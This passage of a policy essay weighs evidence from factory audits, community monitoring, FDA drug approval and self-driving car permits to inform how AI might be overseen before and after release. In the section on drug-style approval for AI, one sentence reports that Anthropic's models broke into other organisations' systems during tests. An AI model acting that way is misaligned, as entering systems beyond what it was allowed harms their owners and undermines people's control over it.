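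Jimmy Donaghey and Juliane Reinecke made the best-known direct comparison of the Accord and the Alliance in *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018), using interviews and documents. They treat the Accord as workers sharing in governance, and the Alliance as companies acting on workers' behalf. The study helps explain who made the decisions and how, but it does not estimate how many injuries either programme prevented. The Accord may well have been better, particularly at making reluctant brands keep their promises, but the available evidence can't show by how much, or whether this was because of the unions' seats or the arbitration clause.

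Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but many factories ignored the rule or had a committee only on paper. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (*Econometrica*, 2024) reports an experiment in which the Alliance's 29 buyers agreed to enforce the rule at a random half of 84 supplier factories for nearly a year. The other half faced the same law without the extra pressure from their customers.

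Enforcement made factories more likely to comply with the law. The stronger committees slightly improved objective measures of safety without reducing wages, employment or productivity. The gains were largest at factories with good management practices. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs, possibly because serving on a committee that couldn't get anything repaired mainly made members more aware of the problems.

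This is the most direct experimental evidence in this field that giving affected people a formal role can reduce risk. But enforcement and participation were introduced together, so some of the improvement might have come only from the attention of the large customers who were watching the factories. The sample was too small, and the period too short, to detect a change in rare serious accidents. The enforcers were private companies with no duty to the workers, and they made a public law effective because a factory that ignored them could lose its main customers.

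### Official audits and public participation

Benjamin Olken compared audits with participation in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in just over 600 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The harm he measured was theft, calculated as the difference between the official accounts and an estimate of what each road had actually cost. To make the estimate, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to see how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, surveyed local prices, and asked villagers what the builders had paid in wages.

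Before work started, a random group of villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project, up from the usual chance of about 4 per cent. The auditors would also read out their findings at a public village meeting. Missing spending fell from about 28 per cent of the cost to about 19 per cent. Officials adapted, with more of their relatives getting jobs on the audited projects. Auditors can easily compare receipts with materials, but hiring a relative who does the work leaves no gap in the accounts.

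Other villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders explained their spending, and some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose and people raised more problems, but the average effect on missing money was small and not statistically significant. The invitations reduced theft from wages, which workers could notice because it came out of their own pay, but not theft of materials, which accounted for most of the missing money. No villager loses much personally when a road contains too little gravel, and few people can judge the gravel's thickness by looking.

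The comment forms worked better when schools handed them out than when neighbourhood heads did, probably because the heads could give them to their allies. Ayres and Braithwaite's worry that the public-interest group could be captured also applies in a village. People who control which members of the public take part can weaken participation without eliminating it.

One trial of community monitoring, covering 50 Ugandan clinics, had a much more impressive result. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported in *Power to the People* (2009) that child deaths fell by about a third in communities that received report cards on their local clinic and met its staff to agree on improvements. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan health centres in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019). They found modest improvements in treatment quality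 and patient satisfaction, but no effect on child deaths or on how much people used the centres.

The larger trial deserves more weight, although Ugandan clinics had improved between the two studies, so villagers may have had less to correct. In both trials, villagers could complain and negotiate, but they could not dismiss a nurse or withhold a clinic's budget. The results therefore count against participation without the power to impose penalties, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if patients had that power.

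### Which features did the work

Oversight reduced harm most reliably when someone independent checked the facts and the findings had consequences. California's inspectors saw the machines for themselves and could order changes. Villagers in Indonesia knew that auditors would come and that their neighbours would hear the results. In Gujarat, plants faced severe penalties and compulsory audits before the experiment, but the penalties had little effect until the board received honest readings instead of false ones.

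Responsible Care lacked both features until 2005, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. But the program may have reduced accidents, which is a reason not to assume that self-regulation never works. It is also a reason to ask how much of each kind of AI harm the developer would suffer.

The evidence for including more people in oversight is weaker than the evidence for making oversight independent. The Indonesian and Ugandan experiments suggest that inviting more people to participate achieves little when they can't see the problem or compel anyone to fix it. The committees Boudreau studied did somewhat better. Their members worked beside the hazards every day, and large customers insisted on compliance. People affected by an AI system may be in the same position as the Indonesian road users. A rejected job applicant knows the outcome but not how the software treated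 thousands of others, so a seat on a committee would help that person little without access to the records.

Re-checking audits, as Gujarat did, should be easier for AI than for factories. A second evaluator with access to the same version of a model can easily repeat a test, whereas a Gujarat plant's emissions could have changed in the ten days between the auditor's visit and the re-check. Knowing what to measure is harder. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and California had decades of experience with unguarded machines. Even honest auditors could do little to protect people from a danger that nobody had thought to check for.

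## Medicines: what approval prevents and what delay costs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must judge a new drug safe and effective before anyone may sell it in the United States, whereas factory inspectors visit plants that are already running. The manufacturer runs and pays for the trials, and FDA staff examine the results. Few products face such binding oversight, so medicines provide the best evidence on whether holding products back does more harm than it prevents.

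The FDA can err by approving a drug that proves harmful or worthless (a Type I error) or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped (a Type II error). Reporters can find a patient whose liver failed because of a bad drug, but a patient who dies of heart disease while a good drug is under review looks like any other heart patient. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, describes patients who die during such delays as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

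This affects how officials behave. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt as saying that Congress had held so many hearings criticising drug approvals that the agency could not count them, but that his staff could not find one about a failure to approve a drug.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide without a prescription in West Germany in October 1957. No West German law required the company to prove to a regulator that the drug was safe. Pregnant women took it, and many of their children were born with missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew the drug in November 1961. Estimates of the number of affected children vary, but a common one is about 5,000 in West Germany and 10,000 worldwide.

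American law already required evidence of safety, but a manufacturer could normally start selling a drug if the FDA did not reject its application within sixty days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the market because she thought the testing inadequate. The United States had about three times West Germany's population, so the same rate of harm would have meant roughly 15,000 affected children. This is only a rough estimate of the harm she prevented, since Americans might have used the drug less. Seidman attributes the country's escape to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should rely on.

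Kelsey's decision did not protect everyone. The law left trials almost unsupervised and did not require doctors to tell patients that a drug was experimental. The American distributor had sent more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors. According to Seidman, about 20,000 patients received the drug, including 624 reported as pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

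Congress amended the law in 1962 to require manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, remove the FDA's time limit, and give the agency power over trials in people. Thalidomide is a strong argument for supervising trials but a weak one for requiring proof of effectiveness. That requirement came from earlier hearings about doubtful drugs sold at high prices.

The paperwork for new drugs grew greatly. The manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

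### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether the 1962 amendments were worth their cost. Manufacturers introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted new compounds from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available. For the years after 1962, it predicted 41 a year, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

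He valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the surplus is half the quantity sold times the gap between the actual price and the price at which nobody would buy. The new drugs introduced in a single year produced a surplus of $51.9m a year before the amendments and $9.9m a year afterwards. He treated the $42m difference as permanent and, using an interest rate of 10 per cent, calculated a loss of $420m (42/0.10) for each year the amendments were in force.

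He weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if manufacturers had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen once doctors had used them. But the new compounds of 1960 to 1962 had an average market share of 8.3 per cent both one year and four years after launch. From a deliberately pessimistic reading of the American Medical Association's drug reviews, he estimated savings of $100m to $150m a year, though he thought the true figure was less than half that. After adding $50m in costs from weaker price competition, he concluded that the amendments cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drugs.

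Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) make the most damaging criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. They point out that Peltzman's equation leaves out everything else that might have caused the decline in new drugs. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide might have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious without any new law, and advances in toxicology might have led companies to run more expensive tests anyway. They therefore propose a comparison with Britain, where similar companies worked under different rules.

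Peltzman had made a simple comparison of this kind himself. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 per cent. His equation implied a fall of 66 per cent over the later period. He thought the comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also needed American sales and might drop a drug that was too expensive to test for the FDA. Even a fall of 54 per cent is large, so the amendments probably reduced the number of new drugs considerably.

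The value of the missing drugs is less clear. The FDA replied that the flow of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues answered that doctors have no agreed list of important drugs, and that most academic lists show a decline.

Peltzman's estimate of waste also assumes that doctors can recognise a useless drug within four years. Many patients recover without treatment, and Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without a large controlled experiment. Steady sales could therefore mean that doctors had not discovered that a drug was useless. In its review of older drugs, the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective by 1984. Many of these combined several ingredients. Peltzman left such drugs out of his main estimate and admitted that the omission might matter.

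The 1973 article also leaves out safety. In a longer study, Peltzman compared occasional disasters like thalidomide with delays to major treatments and still found a net loss. Seidman calls this comparison highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters the amendments prevented.

The heart drug practolol illustrates both errors. Peltzman mentioned it at a Senate hearing in 1973, when it was available in Britain but not in the United States. It suited some patients with asthma who could not take the American alternative, so the delay harmed them. In the mid-1970s its manufacturer withdrew the tablets from general use because they had damaged patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen.

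Some of the delay came from how the FDA worked rather than from the law. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one unusually suspicious official had been able to block them. The FDA began removing such bottlenecks, and in 1974 William Wardell, a pharmacologist and one of its leading critics, told Congress that it had improved markedly.

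People affected by drug regulation have also wanted different things from it. Consumer groups supported the 1962 amendments, but in October 1988 the AIDS campaign group ACT UP demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Giving patients more say, especially those with a fatal disease, may therefore make a regulator less cautious.

### Faster review after 1992

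The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 offers a more direct test of the harm delay causes. Manufacturers agreed to pay fees to let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted target decision times of six months for drugs it considered especially valuable and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

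In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005, published in 2008 as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimate that faster access to drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimate that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. This second estimate is deliberately high, because it attributes every withdrawal after the Act took effect to the Act and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

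The gain is less certain than it sounds, because Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of earlier sales and converted it into life-years, rather than counting patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun later put the economic gain at $18bn to $31bn and the safety cost at no more than $5.6bn to $16.6bn. Together these figures imply that the conversion valued a year of life at about $100,000. The higher safety cost implies a value of $300,000, which would reduce the gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years. The gain would still exceed the loss, but only just at the lower end.

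A count of withdrawals misses the harm done by drugs that stay on the market. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and the serious reactions reported to the FDA within two years of each approval. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* summarises her results for 310 drugs, which had 96,751 reported serious reactions, including 17,797 deaths. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 per cent more serious reactions and 11 per cent more deaths, after Olson adjusted for how widely each drug was used, its novelty and patients' other conditions.

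This loss can be roughly compared with the estimated gain from faster review. Eleven per cent of 17,797 is about 2,000 deaths. If each person who died lost ten years of life, the total would be about 20,000 life-years, far below even the smallest estimate of the gain. But doctors do not report every reaction, and the comparison depends heavily on the share they report, which nobody knows precisely. If they reported only one death in ten, the loss would be close to 200,000 life-years, roughly equal to the gain. A report also does not prove that the drug caused the death.

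Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found more serious reactions among more novel drugs, which the FDA also tries to review fastest. Novelty could therefore explain some of the link between faster review and harm. Olson's adjustment for novelty reduces this problem, but sicker patients may still be more likely to receive the drugs the FDA reviews fastest.

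Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline with drugs approved at other times in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). The drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later. This suggests that reviewers under time pressure may miss things or settle doubts too quickly. However, difficult applications probably take longer to review, so drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

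The 1992 Act used both extra staff and deadlines to speed up reviews. Its fees also raise the risk of regulatory capture. Wolfe (2014) discusses this concern in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, citing a study that found more serious warnings and safety withdrawals after the Act. But once Olson accounted for the speed of review, the fees themselves had little association with adverse reactions. Her evidence suggests that hurried reviews were the danger and gives less support to the idea that the fees corrupted the agency.

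### How much caution each disease needs

The right balance between the two errors depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) use American data on the burden of different diseases to estimate how bad each error would be, then look for the standard of evidence that minimises the expected harm from both together. Under the usual standard, a worthless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, a 2015 version of the paper puts the best figure at 27.9 per cent. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, the best figure is below 2.5 per cent, so the usual standard is too lenient.

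To illustrate the difference, suppose companies test 100 useful drugs and 100 worthless ones, in trials large enough to give a useful drug an 80 per cent chance of passing at the usual standard.

| Chance that a worthless drug passes | Worthless drugs approved | Useful drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 20 |
| 27.9% | 27.9 | 1.3 |

Under the looser standard, regulators approve about 25 more worthless drugs and about 19 more useful ones. This is worthwhile if rejecting a useful drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a worthless one. That is plausible for pancreatic cancer, where patients without a treatment will soon die. It is much less plausible for a mild disease, where a worthless drug with bad side effects could leave patients worse off than no drug.

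The FDA is still looking for faster and more flexible ways to review drugs. In June 2025 it announced vouchers intended to cut review times for selected drugs to one or two months. It has also drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blog post on the draft, calls it disappointing that the draft's first proposed approach is to calibrate these trials to the conventional limit on Type I errors (false positives). The law that authorises the FDA's drug review fees is due for renewal in 2027.

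### Drug-style approval for AI

Several people have proposed a similar system for AI. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a specialist federal agency should review the most dangerous algorithms before they reach the market. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies release a system to very large numbers of people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. *Safe before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also bases its proposal on the FDA and would require developers to prove that their most powerful models are safe.

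Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They expect the cost of building a given model to keep falling, so that people without a licence will be able to build it too. They also think licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect many products. When a leading company proposes licences, caution is reasonable because that company can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can.

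Carpenter, who had studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell raise different problems in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They point out that the regulated product is hard to define when several companies contribute to one system, and that regulators do not yet know which harms to test for. They do not rule out approval, but expect it to work better once evaluators have improved their tests and governments have learned from other kinds of AI regulation.

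Approving AI like a medicine is difficult partly because the product can change after approval. A pill sold ten years after approval contains the same compound that patients took in the trial, but a developer can change a model every week, and customers can connect it to new tools. A licence for the first version would provide little assurance about the tenth, while a full review of each version would take longer than the version stayed in use. The FDA partly addresses this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each one must pass, and then make them without a new application. This works best when the device's purpose is clear.

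A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The FDA judges a drug against the manufacturer's claims, such as that it lowers blood pressure, and a trial can check each claim. A chatbot's developer may claim only that it is helpful. In the analysis by Isakov and colleagues, the best level of caution also varies with the use. The same model might help a doctor treat a fatal disease, write advertisements and help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and a single decision to approve or reject it can't apply the right standard to all three. Approval, like the performance standards used for cars, seems better suited to AI systems with one job, though regulators could set separate limits on the most dangerous abilities of a general-purpose model.

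AI also differs from medicines in whether the people at risk have consented. A patient with pancreatic cancer can reasonably accept a large risk because they are also the one who may benefit. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model, and has not agreed to any risk in return for its benefits. This favours more caution with AI than drug studies would suggest for consenting patients. Thalidomide is a closer comparison, since the children it harmed had no say in whether their mothers took it.

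Delaying many AI products would probably do less harm than delaying medicines, because people can usually keep using an older model while they wait. Delaying a system that finds cancers doctors miss could still do serious harm.

The thalidomide case is also relevant to when approval should begin. In the United States, the tablets harmed children while the drug was officially still being tested, because the old law controlled sales but barely regulated trials. The 1962 amendments closed this gap by requiring manufacturers to submit a plan before testing on people and letting the FDA change or stop the trial. A licence required only for public release would leave a similar gap in AI, where Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A rule equivalent to the 1962 amendments would cover a laboratory's riskiest experiments as well as its products.

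## Self-driving cars: permits, crashes and waiting

Companies test self-driving cars on public roads, where the cars can injure pedestrians who never agreed to take part. As with thalidomide in the United States, the danger begins before the product goes on sale. States differ widely in what they require of a company before it starts testing.

### Who oversees the cars

Traditionally, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, a division that doesn't suit software that drives. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes but can only make recommendations, described the resulting gap in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NHTSA had no performance standard for automated driving. It invited developers to assess their own safety on 12 topics and submit the results, but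 did not require this or evaluate the submissions. Sixteen companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes. It can also order a recall, which for driving software usually means an update. In 2025 it gave companies more time to report and dropped some minor crashes from the requirement. It also began revising vehicle standards that assume a human driver. None of these measures requires a company to prove before release that its software drives safely.

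California issues permits in three stages: testing with a human operator in the car, testing without one, and public use. For the first stage, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires trained operators, earlier testing in controlled conditions, crash reports, and a yearly count of how often the software hands over control. The second stage requires constant remote monitoring and more extensive testing beforehand. In January 2019, only one company had reached the second stage and none the third. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides who may carry passengers.

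Arizona had no application process for tests with an operator on board. From March 2018, a company testing without an operator had to state in writing that it met a few conditions, but the state had no procedure for checking this. Texas passed a similarly light law in 2017 and barred its cities from adding their own rules. In 2026 Texas began to require state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. Companies obtain it largely by certifying that they meet the state's conditions.

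Cities have little formal power in most of these arrangements, though New York City is an exception. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needed the city's permission to begin testing self-driving cars there in 2025, with a trained person behind the wheel. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### Uber in Tempe

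On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

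The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It did not brake hard because Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop that could only make a crash less severe. The operator was supposed to brake in that situation, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests.

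The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the staff in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Their few checks had caught 18 operators using their phones in less than a year. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor.

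The Uber crash fits the argument from incentives better than the argument from knowledge. Uber already used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. After the crash, the company put a second person back in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. Neither the second operator nor the braking required a new discovery. Uber's revised software also avoided the crash in the company's own simulation, braking more than four seconds before the point of impact, but Uber ran that test knowing exactly which crash the software had to avoid.

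The investigators also blamed Arizona's insufficient oversight. The state had not asked Uber to submit any application, and IEEE Spectrum reports that officials had collected no safety information from any developer. Uber had expanded there in December 2016, after California revoked the registrations of cars the company was testing without a permit.

It is less clear that a Californian permit would have saved Herzberg. California required trained, attentive operators, but not two per car. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training and had a rule against phones, so California might well have approved its application unless a reviewer asked how Uber enforced that rule. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that reviewers do ask such questions. All six companies testing in the state applied to the voluntary scheme it introduced after the crash, and officials asked each for more information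 before granting a permit.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. More than a year later, any other company could still test there exactly as Uber had. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

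Most of what is publicly known about Cruise's response comes from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Staff who briefed NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office did not mention it. They meant to play a 45-second video that showed it and answer any questions, but bad internet connections probably kept these officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. Fortune (2024) reports that they also showed journalists an incomplete video.

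The California DMV gives a different account in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), saying that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had played. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use because it considered the cars unsafe and held that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (California DMV, 2023).

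Cruise had left out that its car drove on after hitting the pedestrian, which was the most important fact for judging its software. A careful human driver might also have hit someone thrown in front of the car, but the car drove on because of its software. The DMV had the power to stop the cars on 3 October but took three weeks to do so, partly because it did not know what had happened.

Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the company sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay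 $500,000 and to report on its safety compliance for three years.

The contrast is a reason to be careful with company-commissioned inquiries. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but did not interview the regulators. General Motors was one of its clients, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith observed (Smith (2024)) that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10bn on the company. The fine was trivial compared with that sum, so losing the permits was probably the far more serious penalty.

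According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements before letting driverless services expand. Cruise cars had driven through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines. The commission approved the expansion anyway, less than two months before the crash. The city's firefighters had first-hand knowledge that the regulators needed, but the city had no power to set the requirements itself.

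It is harder to say whether the suspension prevented injuries. The October crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, people would have injured one or two pedestrians over that distance. One crash can't show whether Cruise's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The best justification for the suspension is that the software had a specific, dangerous fault and the company had not been open about it.

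### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58). The counts include collisions with a Waymo car whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked.

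| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Waymo's staff produced these figures, but the crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires, and Waymo publishes a list of them so that others can repeat the analysis. The latest peer-reviewed version, also by Waymo staff, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. An earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, according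 to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The advantage has therefore lasted while the mileage grew almost fortyfold.

The injury-crash rate for human drivers is an estimate. Waymo starts from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes, excluding those on freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower instead of 82 per cent lower.

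The choice of city matters more. Waymo's reported advantage over human drivers is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human injury rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate differs less, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles.

Averages for human drivers also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of cars in a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

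Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been in roughly three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal since children may be crossing. The Austin school district, whose students were at risk, had found the fault through its own records of about twenty such cases.

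### The cost of waiting

If self-driving cars are going to be much safer than human drivers, delaying them means more people die in crashes. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many more in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), written for RAND, an American research organisation. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars are introduced, adopted and improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

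Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years (Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*). In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The number of lives saved in a year is roughly D × s × r, where D is the number of deaths with human drivers only, s is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and r is how much safer they are than human drivers. If D is 40,000 and cars that are 10 per cent safer drive a tenth of all miles, they save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in a decade. Now suppose that early release speeds up learning, so that cars 90 per cent safer than humans drive half of all miles five years sooner. This saves 18,000 lives a year, or 90,000 over those five years. Nearly all the benefit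 in this example comes from faster learning.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether developers need mass use to learn. Waymo's experience suggests they may not. Its cars already had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. This is one company's record, it covers injuries rather than deaths, and Waymo had first done a great deal of supervised driving and simulation. But a regulator that had required 75 per cent fewer injury crashes might have delayed Waymo very little.

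Early release could also backfire. If a shocking crash turned the public against the technology and delayed widespread use by one year, 18,000 more people would die in the example, more than four times the number the first cars saved in a decade.

Nor can anyone in practice use fatal crashes to confirm that a new car is 10 per cent safer. Kalra and Susan Paddock had shown why in an earlier RAND paper, *Driving to Safety* (2016). If people die at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−pn). At the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this chance falls to 5 per cent at 275 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. By similar reasoning, confirming a 10 per cent improvement would take more than 20 billion miles. Injury crashes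 are much more common, so fewer than 100 million miles might be enough to confirm a 10 per cent reduction in those, but deaths might not fall by the same proportion.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology, objects to this kind of arithmetic in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology). He argues that people reasonably treat some risks differently, since they don't dismiss a plane crash just because planes are safer than cars, and that a total doesn't show who benefits and who gets hurt. He also warns that companies keep what they learn to themselves. After an aircraft accident, investigators publish their findings, so the whole industry can improve. If only the company that caused a crash learns from it, the deaths during early release will lead to smaller safety gains than a model that assumes shared learning would predict.

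### Whether stricter permits helped

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but California did not let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. The permits probably caused part of this gap. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on, so Waymo might have started in Phoenix under any rules.

At Waymo's current rates, each million miles driven in San Francisco avoids about six injury crashes. If the permits held back five million miles of driving, they prevented Waymo from avoiding about 30 injury crashes, assuming that the software was already as good as it is now. The delay therefore did fairly little harm while fleets were small. A similar delay to a service that carried a large share of the city's traffic would do far more.

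The permits' benefits are just as uncertain. The NTSB noted in 2019 that no comprehensive study had tested whether any state's rules improved safety. It also reported a criticism that California's yearly count of handovers to the operator may encourage companies to let their software keep driving when the operator should take over.

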